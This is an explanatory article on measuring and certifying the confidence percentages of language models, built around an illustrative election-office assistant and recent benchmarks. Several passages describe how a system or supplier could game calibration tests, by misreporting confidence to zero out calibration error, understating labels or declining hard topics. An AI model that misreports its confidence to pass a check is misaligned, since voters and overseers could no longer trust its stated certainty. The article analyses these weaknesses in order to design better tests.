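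The assistant's percentages are poorly calibrated, but they do help staff find errors. Staff who checked the 40 answers given at 60% would find 14 of the 26 errors, whereas checking 40 answers at random would find about ten. The assistant therefore has some discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, while the constant system has none.

Brier made much the same point in 1950, when he wrote that a close match between forecast and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found the problem in real data. On 842 questions, they compared the confidence that models stated with how often repeated answers agreed. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070, but only half the resolution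 and a worse Brier score. The stated confidence mostly stayed close to the models' average accuracy.

Discrimination matters more than calibration when a buyer is choosing a system, because calibration is easier to repair. Relabelling 90% as 80% takes one line of code, but relabelling can't show which of the constant system's answers are risky, since they all have the same label. Zhu and Ebert make this distinction for weather forecasts, where statistical correction can improve reliability (their word for calibration) but not resolution. The repair still needs checking on new answers. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that calculating the decomposition from a sample makes the score achievable through recalibration look better than it is.

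### Measuring discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Pairing each of the assistant's 74 right answers with each of its 26 wrong ones gives 1,924 pairs. In 672 of them, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 60%. The reverse is true in 312, and the remaining 940 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (672 + 470) ÷ 1,924, or 0.59. The constant system produces only ties, so it scores 0.50.

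A system that uses few percentages produces many ties, so a standard has to specify how to count them. Ties usually get half credit, as in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), but the formula Rabanser and colleagues print for AI agents gives them none. The assistant would score 0.35 under that formula, and the constant system would score zero.

A system with a respectable AUROC can still have to withhold many correct answers to reach a low error rate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a system that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it would have to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of them.

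### Scores that reward honest confidence

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a system gets the best expected score by stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is q and the system states p, its expected Brier score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The system's choice of p affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Squaring the difference between confidence and outcome is essential, because scoring by the plain distance would reward exaggeration. If the true probability were 80%, a system that stated 80% would have an expected score of 0.32, while one that stated 100% would have a better expected score of 0.20.

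Calibration error isn't a proper scoring rule either. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that a system can reduce it to zero by misreporting its confidence. For example, an assistant gives ten answers at 50% confidence and learns that only four were right. It then labels two answers it is certain about as 50% too. Six of the 12 are now right, so the group is perfectly calibrated, but two voters have been told to doubt answers that the assistant knew were correct. A laboratory can prevent this by withholding the results until the test is over. It is harder to stop a supplier from making a system state its expected accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

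The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is the average of −ln(c), where c is the probability the system gave to what actually happened. For an answer at 90%, c is 0.9 if the answer is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The assistant scores 0.588 and the constant system 0.573, so the constant system does better under both rules.

| | Assistant | Always 74% | Assistant after relabelling |
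|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.194 | 0.192 | 0.187 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.559 |
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat confident errors. The Brier score penalizes a wrong answer given with 99% confidence by 0.98 and one given with 99.9% confidence by 0.998, which is hardly any more. The logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence has an infinite logarithmic penalty, which makes the score for the whole test infinite however good the other answers are.

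A severe penalty for confident errors makes sense because they do more harm. A voter who reads "99.9% sure" is less likely to check the answer than one who reads "60% sure". But a pass or fail shouldn't depend on whether the software rounded 99.6% up to 100%. A standard that used the logarithmic score would therefore have to cap the stated confidence, and the choice of cap would affect the results.

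### How grouping changes the result

The assistant uses only two percentages, so the groups are obvious. But a system that can state any value from 0% to 100% rarely repeats one exactly, so testers have to sort its answers into ranges, or bins. They usually use 10 or 15 bins of equal width.

If a laboratory used only two bins for the assistant, below and above 50%, all 100 answers would fall into the upper one. Average confidence would be 78% and accuracy 74%, so the calibration error would be 0.04 instead of 0.08, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) found that an image classifier's calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. They also prove that a system can have no measured error on a given set of bins and a true error of 0.49.

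The choice of bins also affects the measured calibration error when a language model mostly gives a few round numbers, because a small shift in a boundary can move many answers into another bin. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that most stated values were round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, and that moving from 10 bins to 20 changed one model's calibration error by up to about 13%.

Better formulas can't fully solve the problem for a system that can state any value. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that if a system can state any value in a range around 50%, every method of estimating its squared calibration error will be off by at least 0.125 on average for some pattern of right and wrong answers. That is much larger than the assistant's squared calibration error of 0.007. Adding more answers doesn't help, because the true accuracy could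 jump up and down between stated values that are too close together for any sample to separate.

Such patterns are unlikely in practice, and Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure that works well when they are absent. It sorts the answers by confidence instead of binning them, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, and averages the products of neighbouring differences. If a system is overconfident in some range, neighbouring differences there tend to be negative together, so their products are positive on average. If the system is calibrated, the products average out at zero.

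A standard could avoid most of these problems by requiring systems to choose from a short list of percentages, such as 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 95 and 99. Each percentage would then be its own group. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves that calibration error can be tested without further assumptions only for systems that mostly use a limited number of values. A voter would lose little, since few people would act differently at 83% than at 80%.

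### Why small tests mislead

Even a perfectly calibrated system shows some calibration error when tested, because chance moves each group's accuracy away from the stated confidence. The formula uses the size of each gap but not its direction, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with samples of 200 answers in 15 groups, and the standard calculation consistently gave large errors. The overestimate was smaller when each group held the same number of answers.

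The voting test has the same problem. A perfectly calibrated assistant that gave 60 answers at 90% and 40 at 60% would have a measured calibration error of about 0.043 on average. With 400 answers, it would be about half that. Two suppliers therefore can't compare their calibration errors unless they used tests of similar size.

*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) accounts for this by comparing a result with the spread of results that a perfectly calibrated system would produce on the same number of answers. On 100 answers like these, such a system would show an error of 0.08 or more about one time in ten, so the assistant's result is weak evidence of miscalibration.

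The laboratory learns more by examining the two groups separately. If the 90% label were accurate, 48 or fewer right answers out of 60 would occur only about 1.5% of the time, so the assistant is probably overconfident at that level. At the 60% label, 26 of 40 answers were right, which gives a 95% interval for true accuracy of about 50% to 78%. That interval includes both 60% and 65%, and the laboratory would need about 740 answers at that level to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart.

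The comparison with the constant system is just as uncertain. Its lead of 0.0016 on the Brier score has a margin of about 0.026 either way, so the test doesn't show which of the two would score better on new questions. Even the assistant's discrimination is in doubt, because the 15-point gap in accuracy between its two groups has an interval from about −3 to 33, which includes zero.

### Calibration within topics and groups of users

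Suppose the supplier relabels the 90% answers as 80%, and a new test again finds 48 right out of 60. The label now matches accuracy across all users, but it can still be wrong for particular groups. If 40 of the questions were in English, with 36 right, and 20 were in Spanish, with 12 right, then answers labeled "80% sure" were right 90% of the time in English and 60% of the time in Spanish. The label overstates accuracy for Spanish speakers by 20 points. Accuracy could differ in the same way between questions about deadlines and questions about identification rules.

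Brom and Weigang measured how well one commercial model's confidence transferred between languages. They set a confidence cut-off on English data so that at least 95% of the decisions above it would be right. The same cut-off achieved that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other combinations of language and region.

Recalibrating each language separately would correct the percentages but not how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven models on the same school and university questions in English and 16 African languages. AUROC, which measures this ranking, was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The gap almost disappeared when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages, because the models' confidence ranked those English answers poorly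 too. A low AUROC in one language may therefore reflect how hard the questions are for the model, but the percentages are still less useful to people who speak that language.

A standard can't require calibration within every possible group, because the smallest groups contain a single answer, for which the only calibrated values are 0% and 100%. The standard has to name the groups that matter, and each one makes the test larger. Ten topics in two languages, with two stated confidence levels each, make 40 groups. Estimating accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 370 answers in a group where 60% are right, so the full test could need nearly 15,000.

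### Which quantities can carry a pass limit

Calibration error makes a poor pass limit on its own, because the constant system gets a perfect score. Requiring only "no significant evidence of miscalibration" would be worse, since a supplier could pass by running a small test. With 100 answers, the assistant's error of 0.08 would pass at the usual 5% level. The supplier should instead have to show that the error is below a stated limit. Even then, calibration error is more useful in a report than as a pass limit, alongside the number of answers and the accuracy at each stated percentage.

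Rossellini and colleagues offer an alternative that testers can estimate even when a system states many different confidence values. Their "cutoff calibration error" is the largest net difference between right answers and stated confidence over any range of confidence, as a share of all answers. For the assistant, the largest difference is around 90%, where 54 right answers were expected and 48 occurred, so the error is 0.06. The measure suits decisions that depend on a cut-off. But the guarantee they prove is very cautious and requires about 200,000 answers to ensure an estimate within 0.05 at 95% confidence. The constant system would again score zero.

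Proper scoring rules are harder to exploit, but their values depend on how difficult the questions are. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that the squared error of a calibrated system needn't approach zero, however long the test. This affects the reliability score of Rabanser and colleagues, in which predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 had each given their overall accuracy on the airline tasks as their confidence for every task, predictability would still have risen from 0.76 to 0.84, because GPT-5.5 succeeded more often. A fixed Brier limit would similarly reward a supplier for easier questions. A better rule would require the system to beat a constant forecast on the same questions by more than the margin of error, which the assistant would fail to do.

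A standard can also set a minimum AUROC, but only for a fixed set of questions. Suppose the laboratory adds 100 very easy questions, and the assistant answers them all correctly at 99% confidence. Its AUROC rises from 0.59 to 0.83 and its calibration error falls from 0.08 to 0.045, even though its percentages on the original 100 questions are no more helpful than before.

The most practical limit for the election office is probably accuracy above a cut-off. For example, the rule could require that at least 95% of answers given with a stated confidence of 90% or more are right, and that these make up at least half of all answers. The second condition stops a supplier from passing with a handful of safe answers. Staff would understand the rule, and it fits how they would use the assistant, letting confident answers through and checking the others. The laboratory can also use the ordinary confidence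 interval for a percentage. The assistant gave 60 of its 100 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more, so it meets the second condition, but only 48 of those 60 (80%) were right, so it clearly fails the first.

The rule works only if the lower end of the interval is above the limit. Brom and Weigang compared ways of choosing a cut-off meant to guarantee a given accuracy. When they chose the cut-off that just reached the target in a sample, accuracy fell short in 147 of 190 evaluations on similar data. A method that required statistical evidence for the cut-off met the target in all 190. When they collected new questions from outside the original datasets, even the methods with a safety margin missed the target in two of six cases.

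## What a confidence test measures in a language model

A rule about answers given with "90% confidence" also depends on where the 90% comes from. The formulas work on any number between 0 and 1, and a language model can produce several different ones for the same answer. Suppose a voter asks the assistant when the polls close, and it answers "8 p.m." It might say it is 99% sure and add that the polls "almost certainly" close then. It might also give the same time in nine runs out of ten and have assigned that exact wording a probability of 50%. A laboratory could put any of these into the Brier formula, after converting "almost certainly" to a number, and each would give a different score.

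### Four sources of confidence

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (word piece). These probabilities measure how likely the model is to produce a text, not how likely the text is to be true. If a model asked for a closing time gives "8 p.m." a probability of 50%, "20:00" 45% and "7 p.m." 5%, its top answer has a probability of only 50%, although 95% of the probability is on the same time. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each answer is a single letter. But if the model writes out its reasoning first and concludes B, the probability of the letter B may be close to 100% even if another run would have concluded C.

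Agreement among repeated samples measures how likely another run is to give the same answer. The steady assistant, which always gets the same two questions in ten wrong, would have 100% agreement on those two questions. Small samples also exaggerate agreement. If two answers are equally likely, the more common one appears 6.2 times in ten runs on average, so the tester would record an average of 62% agreement instead of 50%.

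A language model generates a confidence percentage as text, like the rest of its reply, and the prompt determines which event the percentage refers to. *ConfidenceBench* has the model give both its answer and the probability that the answer is correct in the same reply. Rabanser and colleagues ask an AI agent for its confidence after it has finished a task and can see the full record of the run, so it is rating completed work. An agent asked before the same task would be making a forecast and might give a different number.

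How much confidence words such as "probably" convey also depends on the reader. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages how sure an AI model seemed to be in 80 answers per language. Each person gave a range, and the English speakers' ranges were 23 percentage points wide on average. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest expressions than speakers of most other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest ones. A test of a model's wording therefore measures both how the model expresses confidence and how readers interpret it.

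| Source | The event it is about | Available in closed products? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model producing this text | Often not |
| Agreement among samples | Another run giving the same answer | Yes, for the price of more runs |
| Stated percentage | Whatever the prompt asks about | Yes |
| Wording | Whatever readers take it to mean | Yes |

Rabanser and colleagues think ordinary users of the leading models can measure a model's confidence only by asking it for a percentage, because suppliers withhold token probabilities. That seems too strong, since users can also repeat a question and compare the answers, and the researchers' own tests ran every task five times. Repetition is expensive for long agent tasks but not for a question about polling hours.

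A standard also has to specify how much of an answer a confidence percentage covers. Suppose an answer makes five claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is only about 90%. An assistant that displays "98% sure" could therefore be accurate about each claim but overconfident about the answer as a whole.

### How the sources compare

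Much of this research goes back to a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that language models could to some extent judge their own answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites two of the quantities they used. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is right. P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate of the chance that it can answer the question.

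Those results are a poor guide to today's products, partly because later training changes the signals. Terranova and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The extra training generally made token probabilities and agreement better at separating right answers from wrong ones but less well calibrated. It improved the calibration of stated percentages and wording.

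The main comparison covers 23 versions of open models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. Token probabilities had the lowest calibration error, followed by agreement among ten samples, the confidence implied by the model's wording, and the percentages the model stated. Models sometimes expressed less than 25% confidence in an answer chosen from four options, which makes little sense because a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

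The order changed when the researchers removed the options and let a few of the models answer freely. The calibration error was then 0.54 for average token probability and 0.49 for wording. Answering freely is closer to what the voting assistant does, and errors that large would make either signal useless to a voter.

Asking a model for its confidence can also change what the laboratory is measuring. In the multiple-choice test, the calibration error of token probabilities was 0.11 under a plain prompt and 0.28 when the model also had to state its confidence in words. Grimbly used one prompt to obtain token probabilities and another to obtain stated percentages, and the two prompts led to the same answer only 73% of the time on school and university questions in African languages. A laboratory that measured the voting assistant's accuracy with one prompt and its confidence with another would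 effectively be combining results from two systems.

Small models are bad at stating their confidence as a percentage. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger commercial models do better. *ConfidenceBench* tested 15 of them on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini got 83% of the questions right and Claude 76%, so Claude's confidence percentages made up for its lower accuracy.

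Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the average score from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The test doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The prompt may explain part of the results, because it defines 25 as guessing randomly among the four options. On questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, the stronger models stated 25% but were right much more often than that. They may have been underconfident, or they may have followed the instruction for what to write when guessing. *ConfidenceBench* acknowledges that stated probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows instructions. A standard would have to print the exact prompt, as it would the exact wording of a survey question.

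### AI agents and faulty marking

Rabanser and colleagues' tests of 15 models provide the best evidence on how confidence has changed over time. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench's airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA's web-browsing tasks, where it fell in some of the newest models.

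On GAIA-like tasks, the agents' confidence percentages have moved closer to the average success rate but are no better at showing which tasks failed. An organisation that looked only at calibration would wrongly conclude that it could now rely on agents to flag their own failures. The method also has a small flaw. When the software couldn't read a number in the agent's reply, it substituted an estimate based on how many errors had occurred during the run, so some of the "confidence" may not have come from the model.

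The τ-bench results also show how marking errors distort a confidence test. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 left after removing 24 that had faults such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose, and predictability improved for almost every agent, most clearly in calibration. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably.

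The mechanism is easy to work through. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and says so every time, so its calibration is perfect. The markers wrongly fail 5% of its right answers. Its measured accuracy is then:

0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

The system now looks overconfident by almost five points, although every percentage it gave was accurate. Its Brier score nearly doubles, from 0.048 to 0.090. Passing wrong answers by mistake hardly compensates, because there are so few of them. If the markers also passed 5% of the wrong answers, measured accuracy would rise by only a quarter of a point. As a system gets more accurate, a larger share of marking errors lowers its score.

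This explains why correcting Humanity's Last Exam reduced models' measured confidence errors as well as raising their scores. The τ-bench comparison is slightly weaker evidence for the mechanism than it looks, because the researchers dropped the faulty tasks instead of re-marking them. Dropping tasks that agents often fail would make an overconfident agent look better calibrated even if the original marks were right. An agent should perhaps also be less confident when an instruction is ambiguous.

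Researchers at Princeton University drew on this work in their comments on NIST's draft about benchmark testing. They want the draft to mention asking models for their confidence, which it didn't, and to warn evaluators that faulty benchmarks can distort reliability measures more than they distort accuracy. An answer key that is good enough for an accuracy test may therefore not be good enough for a confidence test.

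### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* points out that a model can get a good calibration score and still make many avoidable mistakes if its confidence never affects what it does. The simplest way for a model to act on low confidence is to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know.

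*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of marking discourages models from saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. The paper reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its marking guide might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing factual errors.

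Their theory also covers an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text. They prove that a model whose probabilities match its training text will make up some facts even if that text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Calibration in this sense means matching the text, so a well-calibrated model can still invent a birthday, and a model that declined to answer would match the text less well.

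Their remedy for the marking is an old one, a penalty for wrong answers, with the addition that the question itself should state the penalty. The tester picks a confidence threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each error, while declining scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right, q, exceeds the threshold, t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for an error is three points (the 2025 paper prints two, but its formula gives three). A model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering. At 70%, it loses an average of 0.2.

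*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models were not told about any penalty, and the last two rows below show the results with one applied afterwards.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
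| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Declined | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Average score, no penalty | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Average score, one point per error | −0.56 | −0.05 |
| Average score, three points per error | −2.10 | −0.46 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the other model. With either penalty, the order reverses, and both models would have done better by declining every question, which gives a score of zero.

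A standard could use this method to test confidence without asking the model for percentages. The laboratory asks the same question under several stated penalties and records where the model switches from answering to declining. If it answers at a threshold of 0.5 and declines at 0.75, its confidence is somewhere between them. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioural calibration". The method works on closed products.

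### Objections to the penalty

People rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so a test that states one may show how well a model follows instructions rather than how it normally behaves, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. This limitation matters less for the voting assistant, because the election office writes the assistant's instructions and can include the same threshold in the test and in use.

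Scoring zero for a refusal is also a value judgement. A voter who asks at noon can telephone the office instead, but one who asks an hour before registration closes may have nobody else to ask. If a wrong answer costs w points and a refusal costs d, answering is better whenever:

q > (w − d)/(1 + w)

With w = 3 and d = 0, this gives the threshold of 75%. If a refusal loses one point, the threshold falls to 50%. The office has to choose these penalties itself, and it might reasonably choose different ones for the last day of registration.

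The penalty also magnifies marking errors. If markers mark 5% of right answers wrong, an answer with probability q of being right has only a 0.95q chance of earning the point. At a threshold of 0.75, answering then raises the expected score only if q is above about 0.79. At a threshold of 0.95 it never does, because even an answer that is certain to be right has a 5% chance of losing 19 points. Training with a strict penalty and an ordinary answer key would therefore teach a model not to answer.

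Stating the penalty may also add little. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors on four models: the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. For GPT-5, this cut plain accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When errors carried a one-point penalty that the question didn't mention, the method raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated the penalty, the method raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. The hidden penalty was therefore enough to make the method worthwhile, and stating it mainly helped the unmodified model, whose score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. With the penalty stated, the method also helped when the penalty was zero, but in that case the researchers had changed it to pick the better of two answers instead of declining.

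All four unmodified models scored below zero when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points. They answered too often even though they were told the penalty, which is strong evidence of overconfidence on these questions.

It is less certain that new marking rules would change what developers build. The experiment shows which method wins under each rule, and the claim that developers follow the scores is an inference. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so accuracy can't be the only thing that counts. There is better evidence that rewards matter during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that rewarding models only for right answers often damages their calibration. They added a Brier term, so a model that states confidence c earns one point for a right answer, minus the squared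 difference between c and the outcome. If its true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is:

q² − (c − q)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence c equals q, the probability that its answer is correct. This maximum rises with q, so maximizing the reward does not require trading accuracy for calibration. In the paper's experiments, this reward improved both.

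### Benchmarks that score refusals

Several benchmarks now count refusals in different ways. AbstentionBench (2025) tests whether models decline questions that have no answer. *ConfidenceBench* cites AbstentionBench's finding that training models to reason can make them worse at this. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 50%. Humanity's Last Exam publishes calibration error beside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure made-up answers, since a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

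AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, reports a "hallucination rate" as well as accuracy. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57%, the highest at the time, and a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. These can't be shares of the same total. The hallucination rate appears to be the share of questions the model answered wrongly, rather than declined, out of those it didn't get right. If so, GPT-5.5 answered a little under 40% of all questions wrongly and declined only about 5%. A buyer who read the rate as a share of all answers would think the model was wrong more than twice as often as it was.

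A benchmark's scoring rules can also reward refusals. *ConfidenceBench* scores each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence so that models can't improve their results by skipping hard questions, but a model that refused every question would still score 0.1875 on average and beat five of the 15 models. Most refusals came on questions about exact words in well-known books, and most of those refusals were about copyright. GPT-5 Nano refused 19% of all questions, so its calibration score partly reflects its copyright policy. Scores on a voting test could similarly reflect both a model's uncertainty and its supplier's rule against discussing politics.

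### Forecasts, where the answer comes later

Forecasting avoids many of these problems. If someone asks in May whether a law will pass by August, the answer doesn't exist yet, so it can't have leaked into the training data. The probability has an obvious meaning, and events outside the laboratory eventually determine the answer. People still have to write a clear question and judge the outcome, but they can agree on the rules before anyone knows which forecast those rules will favour.

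AI systems have become very good at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026 on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines (news agency AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

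These results show that AI systems can produce useful probabilities, but not that a chatbot's percentages are accurate on ordinary questions. The entrants were built for the contest, and a forecasting score depends on both knowledge and calibration. Forecasts also concern events that haven't happened yet, such as a parliament's decision three months away, whereas a polling station's closing time is already settled, and the assistant's main risk is relying on last year's leaflet. A system could be excellent at judging how uncertain future events are and still be poor at noticing that its own documents are out of date.

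Some voting questions call for a forecast, such as whether a ballot posted on Thursday will arrive by Tuesday. If the assistant gives a 90% chance, the election office can later count how many of that day's ballots arrived in time. But 1,000 ballots wouldn't be 1,000 independent tests, because one postal strike could delay them all.

### An illustrative clause for the voting assistant

The clause below, invented for illustration, restates the earlier rule about accuracy above a cut-off as a test a laboratory could run.

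1. The laboratory shall test the assistant through the public website, in the version that voters will use.
2. For each question, the assistant shall either decline to answer or display one of these values with its answer: 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. The value is the probability that the answer contains no false statement and leaves out no condition that applies to the voter.
3. The laboratory shall draw 1,000 questions in English and 1,000 in Spanish at random from last year's enquiries, and shall keep them from the supplier until the test is over.
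4. Two qualified people shall mark each answer without seeing the displayed value, and a third shall settle disagreements. The laboratory shall then have other markers recheck every answer marked wrong and a random sample of those marked right.
5. In each language, the assistant shall display 90% or more on at least 500 answers. The lower end of the one-sided 95% Wilson interval for the share of those answers that are right shall be at least 95%.
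6. The laboratory shall report the number of right, wrong and declined answers for each topic and each displayed value.

An assistant that displayed 90% or more confidence on 700 answers in one language could get up to 25 of them wrong and still pass. The recheck in item 4 is important because that allowance is small. Suppose the assistant gets 14 of the 700 wrong, but the markers also mark 3% of its right answers as wrong. They would report about 35 errors, so a good product would fail.

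The clause is still easy to game. Suppose an assistant displays 99% on 500 answers, of which 495 are right, and 90% on another 250, of which 225 are right. Both labels are exactly accurate, but 30 of the 750 answers are wrong, so the lower end of the interval is 94.6% and the assistant fails. If the supplier changes the 90% labels to 80%, only the 500 answers labelled 99% count, and the assistant passes easily. The supplier can benefit from understating the assistant's confidence because a cut-off rule, unlike the Brier score, is not a proper scoring rule.

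The supplier could exploit the same gap in a more harmful way. Item 5 sets no limit on answers below 90%, so the assistant could display "80% sure" on 250 answers and get half of them wrong. If the committee then required accuracy to match every value that appears at least 100 times, the supplier could spread those 250 answers across 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% so that no value appeared 100 times. Pooling all the lower values would prevent this, but underconfidence at 50% could then cancel out overconfidence at 80%.

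The assistant can also pass by refusing to answer some questions. If one question in ten is about exceptions to the identification rules, it can decline all of them and still give far more than 500 confident answers. Under item 6, the report would show these refusals, but the assistant would still pass. Setting a minimum number of answers per topic would prevent this but require a larger test.

The supplier could also ignore the model's own signals and run trials instead. If the assistant got 99% of deadline questions and 80% of identification questions right, the supplier could label each answer with the figure for its topic. This might pass the test honestly, and voters would get accurate labels, so it isn't obvious that the clause should forbid it. But an identification answer would get the same label whether the assistant had found the right rule or misread it, and that label would still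 be 80% on the day the law changed.

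## Whether a test result holds in use

A certificate can become outdated, like a label that still shows 80% after the law changes. It records how one version of a system answered one set of questions on certain dates, but the election office needs to know how the assistant will answer real voters in the last week before an election.

### The model and the product around it

Companies usually offer a language model to the public through a website or app, and to programmers through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions to the model. Evaluators often use the API because they can send thousands of questions automatically.

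A model's answers can change depending on whether it is tested through its API or on the company's website. In an early example from Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, a reporter asked Anthropic's Claude whether climate change was a hoax. Claude answered through the API that there were reasonable arguments on several sides, but on the website it firmly rejected the idea.

The same issue came up before the US midterm elections of November 2026, in a test of seven chatbots commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported on the test for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and the nonprofit's founder gives the main figures in a press release, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9%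 of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, the average for the other four was about 7%.

According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of the work through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had separately checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

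The precision of that comparison depends on the number of answers. If about one answer in three is wrong by either route, comparing 100 answers from each gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, too wide to rule out a real benefit from the safeguards. With 1,000 answers from each, the margin is about four points. A standard that allowed testing through an API could require the tester to run a comparison of that size and publish it.

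The website also shows users information outside Claude's answers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that directs people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of election information. Claude's answers could be equally wrong on the website and elsewhere, but a voter on the website would also see a link to the right deadline. Scoring only the text ignores the banner, while giving credit for the banner requires assuming that voters follow the link.

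Claude was also changing around the time of the test. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported on 17 October that Claude would start answering questions about polling places and identification by state later that month. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently changed the website's default instructions to improve responses to people who ask for voting advice. By election day, the figure of one in three may have applied only to a version of Claude that was no longer available. The changes may also have made no difference to accuracy, and only repeating the test could show whether they did.

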